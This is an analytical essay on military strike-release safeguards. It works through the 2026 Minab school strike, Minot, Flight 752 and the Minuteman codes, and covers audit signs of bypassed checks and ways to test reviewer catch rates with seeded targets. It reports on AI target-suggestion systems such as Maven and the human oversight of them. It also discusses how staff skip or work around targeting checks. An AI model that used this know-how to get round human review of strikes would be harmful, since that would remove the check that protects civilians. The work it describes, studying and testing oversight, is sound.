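Shared video helps when the JTAC and the aircrew are looking at different things, but it can't show what the sensor doesn't detect. At Kunduz, it would have let the JTAC see the building the crew were looking at, and he might have recognised it as the wrong one. At Zabul, it would have shown the JTAC there the same flashes the crew saw, but not the strobes, which the aircraft's pod couldn't detect.

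Software that suggests targets, as Maven does for headquarters staff, could make the problem worse. If it labelled a place "enemy position" on the JTAC's tablet and in the cockpit at the same time, each party might hear the other confirm the label and count that as a second opinion. Little public evidence shows how often JTACs work from such suggestions or how well they challenge them. It would be safer to show one party the suggestion first and ask the other to describe the place before seeing the suggestion.

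Computers are better suited to comparing positions, which people failed to do at Zabul and Kunduz. A system could compare line 8 with the latest reported position of every friendly group, and line 6 with the spot where the aircraft's sensor is pointing, and hold the attack if either pair differed by more than, say, 100 metres. Old reports would limit the first comparison, because a soldier walking at 3 km an hour covers 150 metres in three minutes. The screen would therefore have to show the age of each position. When a group is moving under fire and its last report is ten minutes old, the JTAC would still have to call and ask where everyone is.

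## How release safeguards are bypassed in service

At Zabul and Kunduz, the crews asked for clearance, received it and attacked the wrong people. In other cases, someone skips a step or completes it only on paper. The usual causes are pressure for output, warnings that staff consider a nuisance, the lack of a second person, broken communications, and authority that has gradually passed down to people who were not supposed to have it. Most bypasses are knowing violations, but a check can also lapse without anyone deciding to drop it.

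### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The intended target was an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base less than 100 yards away. The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the base that day, and Just Security notes that no country in the war other than the United States is known to operate Tomahawks.

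The school had once been part of the base. Satellite pictures from 2013 show a single compound, but by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The school also had a website and was active on social media, Air Force Times reports.

The reported death tolls differ. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports 156 civilians killed, including 120 children. Michigan Public (2026) reports at least 165 dead and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) at least 175. UN and Iranian officials counted at least 168, more than 100 of them under 12. Iranian state media reported 182 dead, 168 children and 14 adults. The number 168 appears both as a total and as a count of children, so someone may have confused the two.

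### What the commanders had in front of them

Two investigations by journalists explain how the school stayed on the target list. In the first, Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, three anonymous sources told CNN that senior commanders had approved strikes despite warnings in the targeting databases that the intelligence was badly out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

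*知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of CNN's first report, says that Pentagon leaders kept pressing junior officers for targets before the war and for weeks after it began. Staff at Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, had time to update only the files on "high-tier" targets, such as missile launchers and aircraft that could threaten American forces. Both of the military's target databases showed that information on Iranian targets had to be updated before use, but many low-tier files were still out of date when the war began, and some information was ten years old.

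The second investigation, by Bloomberg, found that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. This tool had no connection to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises the version in the Los Angeles Times. The note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry. The main database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

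If both accounts are right, the commanders knew that the file was old but not that the building was a school. They overrode a warning that the data was old, and the information that would have shown them why this mattered was in another system.

A newer picture might not have been enough. The Decoder cites a New York Times finding that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, at least three years after the fence went up. If so, the old picture should already have shown the fence, but someone would have had to compare it with an earlier one to see what had changed.

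Staff updated the files in an order that made sense for protecting American forces, but it left fixed sites unchecked, even though strikes on them can usually be delayed with the least loss. Suppose a fresh check takes half an hour per file and 1,000 files need one. Ten analysts on twelve-hour shifts would finish fewer than half in 48 hours, while 21 would finish them all. A force that can't find the extra analysts could leave the unchecked low-tier targets off the first day's list and strike them later in the week. Some boats or crews might disperse in the meantime, but the base itself would still be there.

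This remedy works only if a target comes off the list automatically when its file expires, so that someone has to act to put it back. A senior officer's signature would be a weak safeguard, because CNN's sources say senior officers ignored the warnings. The person who can restore an unchecked target should not answer to anyone whose performance is judged by the number of targets struck.

### Whether to blame the software

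More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether the Maven Smart System had picked the school. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blame human analysts. The base was probably already on a list that the United States had compiled over decades, so no model needed to find it. People would have reviewed the targets again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they noticed anything odd, they would commonly ask for software to check satellite pictures for changes, but it is unclear whether anyone did.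 Albergotti's sources thought AI would have been less likely to make this error, because it could have searched far more material, including a business listing that mentioned the school.

O'Connor, however, cites press reports in which US officials blamed over-reliance on AI as well as outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Even if no model selected the school, software that prepares strikes in minutes can leave people with more files than they can check. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that only copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. Lawfare also blames the way the department selects targets, whether or not AI was involved.

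The public evidence supports blaming the target file and the decision to use it without checking it. The evidence is not yet enough to show how much Maven added to the pressure, because that depends on who reviewed this target, for how long and on which screen.

### The unreleased inquiry

Central Command ordered a formal investigation in March. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that such inquiries usually include sworn statements or interviews and can lead to disciplinary action. An officer from outside the command submitted an initial report in April, according to lawmakers. The Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November.

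Cohen describes a second gap, in the damage assessment that analysts normally carry out in three stages after a strike. The first two stages, which cover basic questions such as whether the weapon hit its intended target, were complete within a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. By early July, nobody had ordered the third, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency usually reviews all the relevant intelligence. CNN's sources also said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, even though commanders still bombing Iran could have used it to avoid similar mistakes.

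A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the military. That could justify a delay in assigning blame, but it is a poor reason to withhold a warning about old target files from people still using them.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, which Article 57 requires. This target could not move, and the pressure to produce targets came from the commanders' own headquarters. Both facts weaken what would be their best defence, that rechecking every file was not feasible in the opening hours of a war.

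Few changes to targeting procedures have become public. Central Command restored a few civilian-protection posts during the war, and the Pentagon announced an initiative on AI agents. Some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public maps and send anomalies to a person. As far as public reporting shows, vetting the underlying intelligence is still optional, and commanders can still override a warning about old data.

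### Warnings that apply to almost everything

A commander learns little from a warning that a file is old if most of the files are old. Bloomberg found that target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were sometimes 10 or 20 years out of date, so American staff had probably worked with such files before. If nothing obviously went wrong, they had reason to treat the warning as a formality even before they became habituated to it.

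The remedy is to warn analysts about the specific danger in an old file, such as a school near the target, rather than about the file's age. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 files are out of date, and that a comparison with public maps finds a school, clinic or market close to 50 of the targets. At half an hour each, checking those 50 files would take analysts 25 hours, compared with 400 hours for all the old files. At Minab, the analyst would have seen a warning that there was a school within 100 yards.

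The shorter list would miss a school that isn't on the map, and it doesn't cover the other 750 old files. The force would still need to check those files, but it could start with the places where an error would kill the most civilians.

### When the second person has gone

Civilian-harm teams in the US military helped planners confirm that targets were military, listed places not to strike and suggested smaller weapons. ProPublica reports that this work was sidelined when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "lethality" a priority. He cut the teams by 90%, according to Michigan Public. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one.

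The nine missing members of the ten-person team would have asked a different question from the analysts who were updating missile launchers, though nobody has shown that they would have found the school. If each member could examine 15 targets a day, the full team could have covered 1,000 in a week, while the one who remained would have needed more than two months.

A second person can also be present but skip the check. On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber, which was due to take them to Louisiana for retirement. All twelve should have carried dummy warheads, but six had nuclear ones. Staff had changed which missiles were to go, and the crew who collected them skipped the required inspection. An officer on the aircraft looked only at the six missiles under one wing, which carried dummy warheads, and signed for all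 twelve.

The bomber stood overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require, then flew to Louisiana the next day. Nobody noticed the warheads until about 36 hours after they left storage. Air Force investigators blamed a decline in standards at both bases, where staff had come to use an informal schedule instead of the official one.

The two-person rule gave no protection at Minot because nobody knew it applied. Each group assumed the previous one had checked the missiles, much as the less experienced nurses seem to have relaxed when a colleague was due to check after them. Storing live and dummy warheads in separate buildings would have prevented this mix-up without relying on anyone's attention. Where that isn't possible, each person should have to record something found only on the object, such as its serial number, and a computer should compare it with the order.

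### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

Iran shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 on 8 January 2020, minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq, and its air-defence crews were expecting a response. The government had kept the airspace open.

According to the final report by Iran's civil aviation authority (2021), the crew of a mobile missile launcher had moved it that night without realigning it with north. Its bearings were wrong by 107 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport seemed to be coming from another direction. The operator tried to report the target to his coordination centre, but the message did not get through. Iranian rules forbade him to fire without an order, even if he had lost contact. He fired anyway, less than a minute after detecting the aircraft,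 and launched a second missile about half a minute later.

The procedure required the operator to get consent from the centre and, rightly, to hold fire if no reply came. But the launcher could fire without any signal from the centre, so the safeguard depended entirely on a frightened operator obeying the rule. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the force responsible, said that the operator had ten seconds to decide and that communications were disrupted.

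Iran fired the missiles, and its own account puts much of the blame on one crew. A Canadian forensic team concluded in 2021 that the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target and found no evidence of a premeditated attack. But it held more senior Iranian officials responsible for the conditions that made the error possible, including the decision to leave the airspace open.

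A lock that opened only on a signal from the centre would have saved the airliner, but it would also have disabled the launcher whenever an enemy jammed the link. Closing the airspace for the night would have protected civilian passengers without weakening the defence. A second radio channel and a compulsory check of the launcher's bearings after each move would have dealt with the other two failures without slowing an engagement.

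Firing the second missile is harder to excuse. If the operator had been required to try contacting the centre again first, he would have had another chance to learn what he was shooting at, though the first missile may already have doomed the aircraft.

### The Minuteman codes

A safeguard is also bypassed when the written rule reserves a decision for someone senior but the people below can make it alone. Formal delegation, such as Eisenhower's to some nuclear commanders, is not a bypass.

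In the best-known allegation of this kind, Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for the Minuteman nuclear missile, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force, had set the missiles' unlock codes to eight zeros and left them that way until 1977. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had ordered the locks in the 1960s so that crews could not launch without a code from higher authority. According to Blair, the command worried more about a lock delaying a valid launch than about an unauthorised one.

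The Air Force denied this in a reply to Congress that became public in 2014, stating that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. No public document settles the dispute. Blair had served in the launch centres, but he was describing events from decades earlier, and the Air Force published no records of the codes it did use.

If Blair was right, an inspector who checked only whether the locks were installed would have reported that they were. In his account, the motive came from the "always/never" dilemma, because an organisation that cared mostly about "always" ran a control meant to ensure "never". A force can avoid that conflict by having another organisation set and inspect the codes. Delegated authority in conventional targeting needs similar outside review, and it should expire on a fixed date unless someone senior renews it.

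### Signs in the records

Most bypasses leave traces, but each trace can have an innocent explanation that an auditor has to rule out.

| Cause | Visible sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure for output | Approvals rise and rejections fall when headquarters asks for more targets, or staff log checks in impossible times | Staff did most of the work earlier |
| Nuisance warnings | Staff override nearly every warning, often with the same stock reason | Most of the warnings are false |
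| Missing second person | Two approvals come from one workstation seconds apart, or from the account of someone who is off duty | Two people share a desk, or the roster is wrong |
| Broken communications | A launch or a drill has no matching order at headquarters | The order came by voice and nobody logged it |
| Authority moved downward | People approve strikes from posts that are not on the authorised list | A commander delegated the power but did not record it |

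Some bypasses can be detected by comparing the time logged for checks with the length of a shift. If one reviewer logs 120 ten-minute checks in an eight-hour shift, they add up to 20 hours of work. Either the checks were shorter than recorded or several people used the reviewer's account.

To interpret an override rate, an auditor needs an estimate of how many warnings were true. Suppose 20 out of 200 warnings were true. A careful team would override the other 180, or 90%. If the team overrode 198, it heeded at most two warnings, so the auditor can conclude that it overrode at least 18 true ones, even without knowing which warnings were true.

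These records help only if people outside the unit can see them. A commander who asked for more targets has little reason to look for signs that his staff skimped on reviews to supply them. If supervisors punish short reviews, staff may also leave files open while they do something else, which lengthens the recorded times without improving the reviews.

### When the rule is at fault

People who work around a rule sometimes understand the job better than whoever wrote it. If a rule requires two logins but the night shift has only one officer, someone will share a password. Disciplining that officer still leaves the shift one person short, so the force has to change either the roster or the rule.

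The requirement to update every Iranian file before use may have been a rule of this kind. If most of the files were out of date and Central Command lacked the staff to check them, following the rule fully would have meant cancelling or postponing much of the opening attack. Commanders could reasonably have called that unworkable and asked for a narrower rule, such as compulsory checks for fixed targets near civilian buildings. According to CNN's sources, they instead went ahead without the checks, which left the school with no more protection than a missile site in the desert.

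The Iranian rule against firing while out of contact is easier to defend, because the launcher was near an international airport and civilian flights were taking off. The same rule could lead to the loss of a warship whose radio failed during a missile attack.

Skipping a check without causing harm is poor evidence that the check was unnecessary. Suppose a check prevents a wrongful strike once in every 100 uses. Someone who skips it 50 times has about a 61% chance of causing no harm, and may conclude that the check was pointless. In targeting, he may reach the same conclusion even after causing harm, because nobody tells him that the building he hit was a flour warehouse.

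A force can learn from workarounds by giving people a legitimate way to report that a rule doesn't fit. An officer who can't complete a check could use a waiver that records the reason, covers one target and expires the same day. A rule probably suits a unit that uses waivers for one nomination in 100, but if the unit uses them for one in three, someone senior should decide whether it needs more people or a different rule.

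## Testing whether the step works

Records can show that staff skipped a check, but not whether the check works when they carry it out. In the running example of 200 nominations, 20 of them wrong, a reviewer who catches 60% of the wrong ones and rejects 5% of the valid ones will log 179 approvals and 21 refusals. A colleague who refuses 21 nominations at random will log the same totals but will stop only about 2 wrongful strikes instead of 12.

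Approval rates are also ambiguous. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) points out that they rise both when a machine becomes more reliable and when approving becomes routine. It advises recording how often operators reject a recommendation, and why. But testers can't judge a rejection without knowing whether the recommendation was wrong, so a test needs cases with known answers.

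### What to measure

The most important figures are the share of wrong nominations that reviewers catch and the share of valid ones that they reject. Testers need both, because a reviewer who rejected every nomination would catch all the wrong ones.

They should also look at the spread of decision times. A reviewer who averages 31 seconds per file may spend 31 seconds on every file, or click through half of them in two seconds each and spend a minute on each of the rest. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on generative AI in software development, recommends comparing the median review time with the time available. It also warns that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing its work. Checking for overrides requires a long run of decisions. If 2% of nominations are wrong, a perfect reviewer has about a 13% chance of seeing no errors in 100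 nominations, but almost no chance of seeing none in 500.

High agreement between two reviewers may mean little, because two reviewers who each refuse 5% of nominations at random will still agree about 90% of the time. The overlap in their misses is more informative. Testers can have both reviewers judge the same known errors separately, then count how many each misses and how many both miss. Those counts give the correlation used in the earlier formula for two reviewers.

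A single catch rate can also hide a decline. Reviewers who catch 20 of 25 wrong nominations in the first half of a shift (80%) and 10 of 25 in the second (40%) have an overall rate of 60%. Testers should therefore spread the wrong nominations across the whole shift and repeat the test over several months.

### Fake guns in airport X-rays

Airports measure catch rates with an established method called threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine occasionally adds a prerecorded picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener gets a message when he spots a fake, when he misses one by not responding in time, and when he raises an alarm although the machine has added nothing. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, screeners whose monthly scores fall below a set standard have to retrain.

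A force could do the same with seeded test targets, which are known wrong nominations placed among others to measure how often reviewers catch them. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, cites a study of airport checkpoint screeners in which projection data showed performance falling after only ten minutes when the workload was high, a decline that a list of cleared bags would not have revealed.

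In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger examined whether the data can support judgments about individual screeners. They recommend combining results until there are enough for statistical analysis, and using a large library of fakes that represents the items screeners have to find. A library for targeting would similarly need examples of old intelligence, mistyped coordinates and misread pictures. Each type of error would need its own catch rate, because a reviewer who catches every mistyped coordinate might still miss schools wrongly listed as targets.

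Altered target files can also look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some projected images look artificial, which may undermine the method. An altered target file might have an odd date format or a missing page. Testers could ask people who know nothing about targeting to sort the altered files from the genuine ones. If they succeed, reviewers may also be noticing signs of alteration rather than the planted error.

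The share of wrong nominations in the test also affects the catch rate. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that when threats are rare, screeners are less inclined to report them and so detect a smaller share. A test in which half the nominations are wrong will probably overstate the catch rate in a queue where 2% are. But a test with 50 wrong nominations at a 2% rate needs 2,500 nominations in all. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes about 417 hours, or roughly a week for ten reviewers. A force that can't spare the time could use a higher share of wrong nominations and treat the result as an upper estimate.

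### Keeping test targets away from weapons

Airports can show working screeners fake images of guns because there is no gun in the bag, so missing one harms nobody. A reviewer who misses a fake target in a live queue has approved an attack on a real place. Software could remove the target afterwards, but if that failed, the aircrew would receive what looked like an approved target. Reviewers who expected fakes might also dismiss a real threat as a test. The Saratoga and Hawaii accidents both began with people confusing a drill with reality, so fake targets should never enter a live release queue.

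Air-defence crews can face test cases in a simulator, or in an exercise with the firing circuit physically disconnected. A headquarters can replay old target nominations on computers with no link to the release system. These should include both valid targets and errors that later evidence exposed. Testers will also have to construct some errors, because an archive shows only those that somebody discovered.

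A replay must also let reviewers look beyond the target file. In the Minab case, the evidence that the building was a school was outside that file, so a test limited to the file could not measure whether reviewers would have looked for it. Testers should prepare the newer picture, the map and the colleague's answer in advance, and provide each one only if the reviewer asks for it.

Reviewers may be more careful when they know they are being tested. Comparing their decision times in the replay and the live queue gives a rough idea of how much more careful. If they take a median of 40 seconds per file in the replay and 8 seconds in the live queue, their catch rate in the replay is a poor guide to their usual catch rate.

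Offline testing may also do less to keep reviewers alert. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examines whether scattering fakes through a search helps people find rare real targets. Even if it does, reviewers who see fakes only in a monthly replay may not get that benefit between sessions.

### Better judgment or more refusals

A new step can raise the catch rate just by making reviewers refuse more often. Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their tendency to give one answer.

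In a simple model of review, the reviewer has some doubt about each nomination and refuses it when the doubt passes a threshold. Wrong nominations usually cause more doubt than valid ones, but the two ranges overlap. If he lowers the threshold, he catches more wrong nominations but also rejects more valid ones. Better evidence reduces the overlap, so he can catch more wrong nominations without rejecting more valid ones.

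The usual measure of this separation is

*d*′ = *z*(share of wrong nominations caught) − *z*(share of valid nominations rejected)

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. A reviewer who is guessing has a *d*′ of 0. The table shows three invented steps that all raise the catch rate.

| | Wrong caught | Valid rejected | *d*′ |
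|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new step | 60% | 5% | 1.90 |
| Reviewers judge better | 80% | 5% | 2.49 |
| Reviewers become more reluctant | 80% | 14.5% | 1.90 |
| Reviewers also refuse a fifth of the rest at random | 68% | 24% | 1.17 |

The catch rate rises in all three rows, but in the last one reviewers have become worse at telling wrong nominations from valid ones, so the catch rate alone can't show whether a change is an improvement.

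A commander may still want greater reluctance. In the third row, reviewers stop 4 more of the 20 wrongful strikes and lose about 17 more of the 180 valid engagements. That trade is worthwhile if a wrongful strike is more than 4.3 times as bad as a lost engagement. But the commander could probably get a similar result by telling reviewers to refuse when in doubt, without adding a step or any delay.

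Airports can be more cautious than most forces because a false alarm only delays the passenger. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes what follows an alarm, typically a test for traces of explosive and a search by hand, after which the passenger gets the bag back. Refusing a nominated target can also cause only a delay if it leads to a second look at a building, but not if the target is an incoming missile.

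Machines also have thresholds for raising an alarm, and their developers' incentives can affect where those thresholds are set. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems (2025) describes a hypothetical chemical-weapons detector whose developers are rewarded for detecting attacks. Training would penalise missed attacks so heavily that the detector might raise too many false alarms to be usable. A headquarters that praised reviewers only for catching seeded targets would likewise encourage them to raise false alarms.

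The formula for *d*′ assumes that doubt varies equally for wrong and valid nominations, which may not be true. Testers can check this by asking reviewers how confident they are in each answer, then calculating the catch and rejection rates at several confidence thresholds.

### How many cases are enough

Small tests give imprecise estimates. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 seeded wrong targets, the best estimate of their catch rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 72%. For one reviewer who catches 6 of 10, it runs from 31% to 83%, which is too wide to justify retraining that reviewer.

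A perfect score can also mislead when the test is small. Reviewers who miss 5% of seeded targets would still catch all 60 in a test about one time in 20, so the true miss rate after a perfect score could be about 5%. The highest plausible miss rate after a perfect score is roughly three divided by the number of cases. To show that reviewers miss fewer than 1% of errors, a force would need about 300 cases without a miss.

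Comparing two versions of a control takes more cases than measuring one. Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 wrong nominations without a new step and 35 of a different 50 with it. The improvement is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 29. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 60% to 70% would need about 350 wrong nominations in each condition. Using the same cases in both conditions usually reduces that number, because differences in difficulty between cases partly cancel out.

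How precisely a force needs to know the catch rate depends on the decision. In the running example, the step is worth keeping if a wrongful strike is worse than 0.75 lost engagements. With a catch rate of 46%, the threshold would be 0.98, and with 72% it would be 0.62. A commander who thinks a wrongful strike is at least as bad as a lost engagement would keep the step at either rate, so 50 seeded targets may be enough.

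The rate at which reviewers reject valid targets can matter more than the catch rate, because most nominations are valid. If reviewers reject 5 of 100 valid test cases, the confidence interval for the rejection rate runs from about 2% to 11%. With the catch rate held at 60%, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.7. Testers should therefore include many valid targets, especially ones that resemble errors.

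### A fair trial

A fair trial compares the same cases with and without the step. A reviewer may remember a case he has already judged, so testers can divide the cases into two sets of similar difficulty. Half the reviewers judge set A with the step and set B without it, and the other half do the reverse. Within each half, some should begin with the step and some without, in case people learn or tire during the trial. If the step combines a question with a 30-second delay, a third group could have the delay alone, to show whether the question adds anything.

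Nominations in the trial should arrive at the same uneven pace as they do at the headquarters, and mobile targets should leave if nobody decides in time. Otherwise the trial will not count the valid engagements lost to the delay the step adds. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends taking stress, workload and fatigue into account, so some sessions should come at the end of a night shift.

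Testers should repeat the trial with new cases after the reviewers have used the step for several weeks. In the phone experiment, the fixed warning worked much better on the first day than it did three weeks later. A group that has never used the step should judge the new cases too. If only the experienced group does badly, habituation is a likely cause, but if both groups do badly, the new cases may be harder.

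The force should also decide before the trial what result would make it drop the step, because people who have paid for a new control can usually find some measure on which it did well.

### What the official rules require

American rules already require some testing of people and machines together. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) tells operational testers to evaluate whether users can predict and interpret a system's actions, and recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. The overall test plan must include a strategy for evaluating human-machine teaming. Testers must also withhold some test data from the developers. A force could extend this rule by keeping seeded targets secret from the reviewers.

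The manual's list of human-machine measures does not include a minimum catch rate. The department's guidebook on AI-enabled systems says that the ability to assess the quality of a human-machine team "remains incomplete". The guidebook names automation bias and trust among the things to measure, and warns that observing outcomes is not enough, because testers also need to know whether people decided for valid reasons. A reviewer who refuses a wrong target for an irrelevant reason may not refuse the next one.

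The guidebook on autonomous systems adapts the tests to the kind of control. If a person must approve each action, which is roughly a consent step, testers should check that the interface lets that person make an informed decision. If a person only supervises, which is roughly a veto step, testers should check whether the system alerts the supervisor to anomalies and whether the supervisor can respond effectively.

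The manual does not apply to generative AI until suitable test procedures mature, and the guidebook on autonomous systems excludes decision aids that do not physically act. A language model that only recommends targets would therefore fall outside both, although other rules may still cover it. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented test practices but left the assessment of human supervision for later work, partly because it requires experiments with people. They also note that an AI agent that accumulates memory can behave differently from the version testers examined, so a catch rate measured in testing may not hold later.

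Guidance from outside government is more demanding in some respects. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a set of recommendations that 49 specialists helped to write, calls for testing the interface with users and testing the means of human intervention in conditions close to real use. It recommends precise measures over checklists, and independent audits so that governments don't rely on the seller's results. It also says that a failed evaluation may mean not deploying the system.

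The American rules may change soon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would set criteria for testing and make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. But the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The office could therefore have more testing to do but far fewer staff to run trials that involve hundreds of cases and repeat sessions.

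It is unclear whether any armed force has published a catch rate for a release step in service. The West Point experiment measured how often cadets accepted wrong advice, but it used a survey task instead of military equipment. Forces may have run better tests and classified the results, since an enemy who knew which errors reviewers miss could try to cause them. That is a good reason to keep the test cases secret, but a weaker one to withhold the number of cases, the catch rate and the rejection rate. A force could at least show those figures to legislators and independent auditors.
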